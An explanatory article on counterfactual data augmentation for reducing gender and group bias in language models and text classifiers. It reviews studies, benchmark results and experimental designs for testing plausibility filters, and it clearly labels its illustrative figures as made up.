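The researchers then fine-tuned three language models on the gender data: Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). As a control, they also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of unaltered text that mentioned gender, to measure how much of any change came from further training alone. A third comparison used gender-neutral text, in which "they" replaces "he" and "she".

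For Llama 3.1 8B, the table gives three measures of bias and one of general ability. RedditBias compares the probabilities the model assigns to sentences about different groups. CrowS-Pairs gives the share of sentence pairs in which the model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability. BBQ measures the model's tendency to give stereotyped answers to questions that the text doesn't answer. HellaSwag tests whether the model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage.

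| Fine-tuning text | RedditBias (ideal 0) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 0.5) | BBQ (ideal 0) | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.75 | 0.641 | 0.112 | 60.0% |
| Unaltered | −1.16 | 0.603 | 0.016 | 53.6% |
| Gender-neutral | −1.47 | 0.641 | 0.155 | 54.9% |
| Plain swaps | −1.41 | 0.631 | 0.056 | 54.0% |
| Checked swaps | −1.55 | 0.625 | 0.077 | 54.6% |

Fine-tuning on unaltered text reduced the original model's RedditBias score by three quarters, compared with about two thirds for checked swaps. Unaltered text also gave the best result on two other bias measures. Swapped text did slightly better on HONEST, which counts hurtful completions, with scores of 0.117 for plain swaps and 0.121 for checked swaps, against 0.124 for unaltered text. With Llama 3.2 1B, unaltered text beat both kinds of swap on RedditBias and HONEST.

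Görge and colleagues point out that much earlier work compared its fine-tuned models only with the original one. That comparison can't separate the effect of the swaps from changes that fine-tuning on ordinary text would also have produced.

They also expected cleaner swaps to protect the model's general ability, but there is little sign of this. Fine-tuning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's HellaSwag score by about six points, but plain swaps lowered it no more than unaltered text did. Checking the swaps improved the score by 0.6 points in this model, 0.2 points in Qwen, and not at all in Llama 3.2 1B. HellaSwag tests plausibility, so one might have expected damage from implausible sentences to appear there.

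### More female completions for every kind of job

A simpler test showed a clear effect of swapping. The researchers gave each model the openings of 20 sentences, ten about stereotypically female jobs ("The nurse is a") and ten about stereotypically male ones ("The engineer is a"). They generated 100 completions of each and counted the gendered words. With two groups, the imbalance is simply the distance of the female share from one half, so the share can be worked out from the score. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

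| Fine-tuning text | Female jobs: imbalance | Female jobs: share of female words | Male jobs: imbalance | Male jobs: share of female words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2111 | 71% | 0.2904 | 21% |
| Unaltered | 0.0996 | 60% | 0.3036 | 20% |
| Gender-neutral | 0.0540 | 55% | 0.2690 | 23% |
| Plain swaps | 0.3488 | 85% | 0.1384 | 64% |
| Checked swaps | 0.2446 | 74% | 0.0264 | 47% |

Unlike unaltered text, checked swaps brought the male jobs close to gender balance. But checked and plain swaps both made the model mention women even more often in jobs where it already mentioned them more than men. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. In Qwen, plain swaps raised the female share to 98% for female jobs and 85% for male ones.

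The shares combine a general preference for female words with the link between gender and particular jobs. Comparing odds helps to separate the two. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on unaltered text, the odds of a female word were about 6.1 times as high for female jobs as for male ones. After fine-tuning on either plain or checked swaps, they were about 3.2 times as high, so swapping roughly halved the link and checking the swaps did not reduce it further. In Qwen, the ratio fell only from 13 to 12 with plain swaps and to 10 with checked ones, so most of the change in its shares was a general shift towards female words.

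Released models had already shown a similar shift. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from 2024 and early 2025 to begin stories about people in 106 occupations, with 75 stories per occupation from each model. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. Yet in every model, the ranking of occupations from most female to most male matched people's stereotypes better than it matched United States employment figures.

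Chen and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they trained the models to be helpful and harmless. They note that men appeared in 82% of the stories by GPT-2 XL, which had no such training. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and learned from different text, so the comparison doesn't show that this training caused the difference. Whatever the cause, a developer who fine-tunes a model that already favours women could make the imbalance worse by adding only more text about women.

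### Why swapping in one direction overcorrects

Görge and colleagues attribute the extra female completions to one-sided augmentation and to the removal of strong stereotypes. Their counterfactuals replace the originals and only turn men into women, so nothing in the new text weakens the link between women and nursing.

Suppose a text mentions 100 engineers, 90 of them men, and 100 nurses, 90 of them women. A program changes half of the men in each job into women:

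| Job | Women before | Women after swapping half the men | Women after swapping half of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| Nurse | 90 | 95 | 50 |

Changing half the men to women nearly balances the engineers but makes the nurses even more female. Swapping in both directions, as in the counterfactual data substitution of Hall Maudslay and colleagues, balances both jobs without lengthening the text.

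The direction of the swaps matters more here than the loss of the originals. If the program kept every original and added the same copies, 95 of 105 nurses (about 90.5%) would be women, still slightly more than the original 90%. Readers can miss this because researchers call replacing the originals "one-sided" even when the swaps go both ways.

The smaller overcorrection after checked swaps is weak evidence that more plausible sentences reduce overcorrection. The plain text had more than twice as many swaps and probably a female majority, while the checked text probably still had a male majority. Either difference could explain why the model trained on plain swaps produced more female words. The two texts also differed in subject, because the checked text left out political and historical swaps.

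Separating the effect of data quality from that of quantity would require a random sample of 80,279 plain swaps, matched to the checked swaps by subject and number of changed words. Another control would remove the strong stereotypes without swapping anything, because the unaltered text still contained them. Görge and colleagues ran neither comparison and did not report how much results varied between training runs.

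### Adding context and dropping ambiguous sentences

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (February 2026) describes a method called Context-CDA, which aims to preserve a model's command of language while reducing its bias. Plain swaps can differ in style from the text that a model first learned from, and training on them can make it worse at ordinary English. The method has four steps:

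1. A program swaps the gendered words in a collection of news commentary.
2. A larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrites each counterfactual with more context. "He is a nurse", for example, might become "He is a nurse on the night shift at a city hospital".
3. The researchers calculate how uncertain the smaller model that they want to debias, called the target model, is about the meaning of each new sentence. They drop the 30% with the highest uncertainty.
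4. The target model trains on the rest.

The measure of uncertainty is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced for answers to questions. Ordinary entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. Semantic entropy first groups the outputs that mean the same thing. If $c$ is a group of sentences with one meaning, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those sentences, and

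$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x).$$

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France outputs "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. The first two mean the same thing, and merging them gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. The lower figure better describes a model that puts most of its probability on one answer but splits it between two phrasings.

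Two sentences go in the same group if a separate model judges that each implies the other. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that these judgements were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. For Context-CDA, the sentences in each group are alternative rewrites of the same counterfactual.

### Ambiguous is not the same as implausible

Semantic entropy avoids one weakness of likelihood filters, which can reject a sentence merely for its unusual wording. But Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to find arbitrary, incorrect answers, and it was not designed to find faulty counterfactuals. A model that gives several different answers to a question about a capital city probably doesn't know the right one. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a sentence in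 a news article, because there is no single right answer to compare it with.

An odd sentence can have a stable meaning. If every rewrite of "The man is pregnant" says that a man is expecting a baby, the rewrites form one group, the entropy is zero, and the filter keeps the sentence. "The committee tabled her proposal" is ordinary English, but "tabled" means "put forward" in Britain and "postponed" in the United States. If the rewrites split equally between the two meanings, the entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the filter may drop the sentence.

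Adding context could raise the entropy too. One rewrite might place the nurse in a city hospital and another in a village clinic. Neither sentence implies the other, so they count as having different meanings even though both are good counterfactuals. The filter could remove some of the variety that the larger model was supposed to add. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may discard valuable complex sentences.

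The paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained a probability for a whole sentence from BERT, which, unlike GPT-2, doesn't provide one directly.

### Most of the gain was in language ability

The researchers tested five models and gave the fullest results for BERT and GPT-2, both released before 2020. The table uses two scores from StereoSet. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model rates a stereotype as more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score is the percentage in which it rates a meaningful phrase as more likely than a meaningless one, so higher is better and guessing would give about 50.

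| Treatment | BERT: stereotypes | BERT: language | GPT-2: stereotypes | GPT-2: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Plain CDA lowered BERT's language ability by more than 11 points, while Context-CDA lowered it by just over one. The two methods differed much less in stereotyping, by 0.8 points for BERT and 1.2 for GPT-2. On *CrowS-Pairs*, where 50 is also ideal, BERT scored closer to 50 after Context-CDA (53.43) than after plain CDA (54.96), but GPT-2 was slightly closer after plain CDA (50.01 against 50.76).

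A combined score can make the improvement look more like a reduction in bias than it is. StereoSet multiplies the language score $L$ by a factor that depends on the stereotype score $S$:

$$\mathrm{ICAT} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\, 100 - S)}{50}.$$

BERT's combined language and stereotype score is 56.71 after plain CDA and 66.48 after Context-CDA. If only the language score had improved and the stereotype score had stayed at 58.55, the combined score would have been 65.22, so the better language score accounts for about 87% of the gain.

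The language score is still an important check on the stereotype score. INLP, another debiasing method the researchers tested, gave BERT a nearly perfect stereotype score of 49.16 but a language score of 50.25. A model that can hardly tell meaningful phrases from meaningless ones may also have no clear preference for stereotypes.

### Separating the filter from the rewriting

Unlike plain CDA, Context-CDA both rewrites and filters text. An appendix compares dropping 20%, 30% and 40% of the sentences for BERT and GPT-2. At 20%, the language scores were slightly lower, and at 40% the researchers thought the filter removed too much useful text. They chose 30% as the best compromise, although BERT's stereotype scores were higher at that setting.

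The small change in language ability between 20% and 30% suggests that the rewriting did most of the work, since the whole method gained about ten points over plain CDA for BERT. But the appendix has no version with rewritten sentences and no filter, so the first 20% might have mattered more than the next 10%. Nor is there a version that filters plain swaps without rewriting them. The two missing versions would show what each step contributes:

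| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain swaps** | Tested | Not tested |
| **Rewritten swaps** | Not tested | Tested |

The researchers also compared the thresholds on the same benchmarks they used for the main results, which could make the chosen threshold look better than it would on new tests.

The study did not include a model fine-tuned on unaltered text, the control that changed the interpretation of Görge and colleagues' results. Some of the reduction in stereotyping might therefore have come from training on more news commentary. Sentences that were rewritten but not swapped would be a useful second control, because longer and more varied text could preserve language ability whether or not it mentioned different genders.

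### Little advantage in later tasks

A language model's scores for paired sentences may not predict how biased it will be after training for a specific task. So the researchers trained BERT and GPT-2 further on sentence similarity, natural language inference and predicting occupations from biographies, then measured gender bias in each task. For BERT, Context-CDA left less gender bias than plain CDA on sentence similarity and about the same amount on the other two tasks. For GPT-2, the two methods were about equal on all three.

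In 2020, Webster and colleagues found that plain two-sided CDA worked well for BERT on sentence similarity but not on real biographies. For the biographies, they measured how closely the difference in true positive rates between women and men followed the gender make-up of each profession. The slope was 0.29 before augmentation and 0.32 afterwards, a change within the variation between training runs.

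## Testing whether a filter reduced bias

A plausibility filter removes counterfactuals that look implausible, but it also leaves fewer counterfactuals in the training set. None of the filtering studies described above trained a model on a random selection of the same size, so their results don't distinguish the effects of these two changes. An experiment with four training sets can separate them.

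### Four training sets

Suppose a developer has 10,000 human-labelled comments and 10,000 counterfactuals, and a filter keeps 4,000 of the counterfactuals. The last column gives made-up false positive rates for one group.

| Training set | Counterfactuals added to the originals | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 12% |
| Random | 4,000 chosen at random | 11% |
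| Filtered | 4,000 kept by the filter | 9% |

Adding all the counterfactuals lowers the rate by 8 points, and filtering them lowers it by another 3. But the random 4,000 also do 1 point better than the full 10,000, so a third of the filter's apparent benefit comes from using fewer counterfactuals:

$$\underbrace{12 - 9}_{\text{filtering}} = \underbrace{12 - 11}_{\text{smaller set}} + \underbrace{11 - 9}_{\text{choice of sentences}}.$$

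Only the last 2 percentage points are evidence that the filter picked better sentences. If the random set had also scored 9%, discarding 6,000 counterfactuals at random would have worked as well.

Results vary between training runs, so the developer should train several models on each set and draw a new random subset each time. The developer should also fix the length of training in advance. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, filtered rewrites began to outperform plain swaps on bias only after 75 to 85 passes through the data, so stopping earlier could have changed the conclusion. For a language model, the "original" condition should include further training on unaltered text.

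*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) reports an experiment that controlled for training set size, using label-flipping counterfactuals of film and book reviews. The researchers cut the enlarged training set back to its original size, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.04. On one set of counterfactual film reviews, a classifier trained on the smaller mixture scored 0.803, compared with 0.615 for one trained on originals alone. The extra data therefore didn't explain the gain. This control tests augmentation as a whole, though, so a test of a filter also needs the random subset.

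### The Dutch comparison

Bauer and colleagues compared four ways of making counterfactuals for Dutch hate speech detection. The table shows how unevenly the resulting classifiers treated social groups, first in the share of texts they flagged and then in their error rates, with lower values meaning fairer treatment.

| Source of counterfactuals | Number | Difference in share flagged | Difference in error rates |
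|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Swaps that passed a likelihood filter | 49,104 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Language model, free choice of group | 15,175 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Language model, fixed list of groups | 21,562 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Dictionary swaps within a category | 20,393 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The likelihood filter had the largest set and came first on both measures. Size can't explain the whole ranking, because the smallest set came second, but the sets also differed in variety. The dictionary method, for example, could replace "woman" only with "man" or "transgender".

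The comparison also lacks a set of unfiltered swaps. Including a random 49,104 of the roughly 222,500 possible swaps would have shown whether the likelihood rule helped. Bauer and colleagues themselves recommend experiments that vary the amount of training data.

### Which groups the filter dropped

Even a random subset of the right size may mention groups in different proportions from the filtered set. Suppose the 10,000 counterfactuals in the first example are 5,000 gender swaps and 5,000 religion swaps, and the filter keeps 3,500 of the gender swaps and 500 of the religion swaps. The random subset would contain about 2,000 of each. Compared with a classifier trained on the random subset, the filtered classifier might then treat women and men more equally but flag more harmless comments about Muslims, even if its average over all groups improved.

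*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* lists a similar issue with counterfactual methods, that a method may not support fairness for groups strongly associated with hate. These are often the groups that most need the extra examples.

A developer should report the share of counterfactuals kept for each group and each label. The labels matter because a filter can change the balance between toxic and harmless text. In the Dutch data, posts labelled "appropriate" made up 38% of the originals but 32% of the counterfactuals that passed the likelihood filter.

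A fifth training set can separate the effect of this change in mix from the effect of plausibility. It would contain 3,500 random gender swaps and 500 random religion swaps, with labels in the same proportions as in the filtered set. Any difference in results between the two sets would have to come from which sentences the filter chose within each group and label.

### What to measure

The main results should be each group's false positive and false negative rates on real comments labelled by people. Both rates are necessary because a classifier can lower one by raising the other. The CTF gap can supplement these rates but not replace them.

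Suitable test data exist in English. Borkan and colleagues released nearly 2 million labelled comments, including 450,000 with labels for the identities they mention. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) compares comments that mention any identity with comments that mention none. It also uses tweets by members of the United States House of Representatives that mention identities, on the assumption that politicians don't post toxic content. Under that assumption, the tweets can only show whether a filter wrongly flags harmless text, not whether it misses toxic text.

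Small improvements require large test sets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a group's false positive rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each classifier needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

harmless comments about that group. For a fall from 10% to 7%, this is about 1,350. The formula assumes separate test comments for each classifier, and fewer may be enough when both judge the same ones.

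The test should also include identity terms that never appeared in the swaps, like the 12 that Garg and colleagues held out, because a filter might improve results for the listed terms without making the classifier fairer to groups missing from the list. It should also measure accuracy on the ordinary task, to show how much accuracy was lost with any gain in fairness.

### Auditing the kept and rejected sentences

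These measurements don't show whether the filter can recognise a bad counterfactual. Bauer and colleagues give examples of bad ones, such as "speak Dutch" becoming "speak Latina". A language model also mistakenly replaced "black" with "white" in the Dutch idiom "iemand zwart maken" (literally "make someone black"), which means to discredit someone. But the paper does not report how often each method made such errors.

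To check a filter's decisions, people need to read random samples of kept and rejected counterfactuals without knowing which are which. They should judge separately whether each sentence is plausible and whether its label is correct, since a fluent sentence can have the wrong label.

Suppose they approve 85% of the kept sentences and 45% of the rejected ones on both counts. The 4,000 kept counterfactuals then include about 3,400 good ones, and the 6,000 rejected include about 2,700. Before filtering, 61% were good, which is also the share expected in the random subset. The filter raised that share to 85%, but it also discarded 44% of the good counterfactuals, a loss that an audit of only the kept sentences would miss.

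Samples also leave a margin of error. If $\hat p$ is the share of correct sentences in a random sample of $n$, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With 40 correct out of 100 sentences, the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 50%. Narrowing it to about 5 points either side would take roughly 370 sentences. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that other people would dispute the rater's judgements.

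A rare group needs its own sample. If only 5 of the 100 sentences mention Sikhs and 2 of those are correct, the interval for Sikhs is 12% to 77%, which is too wide to be of much use. Reading 100 sentences about Sikhs narrows the interval, but the developer must then weight the results by each group's share of the counterfactuals to estimate overall quality. If 95% of the counterfactuals concern common groups and are 80% correct, and the other 5% are 40% correct, the overall figure is 78%. Averaging the two samples without weights would give 60%.

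### An early scheme for rating test sentences

Fryer and colleagues, in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, developed a rating scheme in 2022 that is still useful, although the language model they tested is now old. They rewrote harmless comments to remove references to a group, then asked raters four questions about each result:

1. Is it fluent and consistent?
2. Does it still refer to the group, openly or indirectly?
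3. Should it have the same label as the original?
4. How similar is its meaning, on a scale from 0 to 4?

To count as good, a counterfactual had to pass the first three tests and score at least 2 on the last. At least two people rated each sentence, and a third settled disagreements without seeing the earlier scores. The raters didn't know which method had produced a sentence, but all three were authors of the paper.

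For comments about Islam, 84.5% of word swaps were good, compared with 62.3% of the language model's rewrites. A smaller test, with 20 comments per group, showed how misleading results from a single group can be. Word swaps succeeded for 80% of the comments about Islam, 50% of those about Judaism and 35% of those about transgender people. The Wilson intervals are 58% to 92% for Islam and 18% to 57% for transgender people, so even these small samples suggest a real difference between these two groups.

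Fryer and colleagues point out that people usually write "athletes" rather than "cisgender athletes". Replacing "transgender" with "cisgender" therefore produces an unusual phrase that still brings transgender people to mind.

The test of Perspective API used only good counterfactuals, because a bad rewrite can change the toxicity score for reasons unrelated to bias. The method of rewriting still affected the result. For comments about Islam, the average score fell by 0.08 after a word swap, 0.15 after a language model's rewrite and 0.17 after the group words were deleted. The swaps replaced Islam with Christianity, so the score would change little if the classifier rated comments about any religion as more toxic.

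### When the test sentences are odd

A model can look biased because it reacts to the unusual wording of a test sentence. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) found a possible example in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*. They inserted the names of six racial or ethnic groups into templates, producing sentences such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics". They measured how often models wrongly labelled positive or neutral sentences as negative, and compared each group's rate with the average over all groups.

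On one set of templates, most of the models made this mistake significantly more often for white people than for the average group. The pattern also appeared when the researchers prompted models without fine-tuning them. English writers often don't mention race when describing a white person, so Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the word "White" made the sentences unfamiliar to the models.

They did not test this explanation directly. Text that names white people as a group may often concern racial conflict, which could also lead a model to expect something negative. The problem may be shrinking. Averaged over three sets of templates, the largest difference between groups in this error was 21 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 2 points for Llama 3 8B.

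The test set could favour either the classifier trained on filtered counterfactuals or the one trained on all of them. If it contains unfiltered swaps, the classifier trained on all the counterfactuals has already seen similar unrealistic sentences and may handle them better. If the developer runs the test set through the same filter, the classifier trained on filtered counterfactuals has the advantage. Using human-checked sentences from a separate source avoids both problems.

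### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

Even a natural swap changes the wording as well as the group. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each group swap with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. Matching the share matters because a larger paraphrase can change more answers. When they paraphrased 5% of a patient description, a Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60%.

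Their first test used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases.

| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% |

The difference is about seven questions for the smaller model, which could easily be due to chance, and about 13 for the larger one, which is statistically significant. Without the paraphrases, the smaller model would have looked twice as sensitive to gender as the larger one, although only the larger one showed clear evidence of any sensitivity.

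Yang and colleagues then revisited a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three medical questions, five measures and two models. Only five tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five involved colourful language in the smaller model, not gender. But the tests used only 100 patient descriptions, so they could have missed a small gender effect.

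The method does detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. It also detected a subtler bias in biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a man to a woman lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of answering "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. But the model was usually so confident that its answer stayed the same. Gender swaps changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did, so a count of changed answers would make the bias look negligible.

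The same baseline would help in judging a filter. In this made-up result, the filtered classifier seems fairer until one looks at the paraphrases:

| Training set | Decisions changed by group swap | Decisions changed by paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All counterfactuals | 12% | 9% | 3 points |
| Filtered counterfactuals | 8% | 5% | 3 points |

Filtering made the classifier steadier in general, but there is no sign that it became less sensitive to the group in particular.

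Paraphrases used as a control can hide a real bias if they change the meaning, because that raises the baseline. They are also usually fluent, so they don't control for the oddness of a bad swap. A stricter control would replace a word unrelated to the group with one that is as unlikely in its context as the bad swap.

### Swaps that make no medical sense

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, tested how five language models rank emergency patients by urgency. They excluded 4,577 obstetric visits from hospital records before sampling. They then took 9,368 patient descriptions based on the remaining records and changed the patient's gender and first name. For 22 descriptions, such as those about prostate or ovarian complaints, the swap would have been medically implausible, so they left these out of the gender comparison but kept them in the accuracy figures.

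Individual models gave the two texts different urgency ratings in 9.9% to 43.8% of the remaining 9,346 pairs. Gender may not have caused all of these changes. When Young and Matthews replaced only the name, with another of the same gender and race, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 9.9% of its ratings, compared with 12.0% for the full swap. Gemini-3-Flash changed 18.5% of its ratings when only the name was replaced and 11.7% for the full swap, but the two tests ran on different online services. When Gemini rated the same text twice, only 0.4% of its ratings changed.

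When a full swap changed DeepSeek's rating, the woman received the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. The ratio was still 1.57 when only the gender changed, not the name. Random sensitivity to wording should push ratings in both directions about equally, so this imbalance is much stronger evidence of gender bias than the 12.0% alone.

Leaving out the 22 cases removed only 0.2% of the sample. The same approach would remove most of the data for religion in ordinary text, where few swaps make sense. It can also miss implausible details outside the main complaint. Young and Matthews kept each patient's medication list unchanged, so some of the remaining pairs may include a man taking a contraceptive pill.
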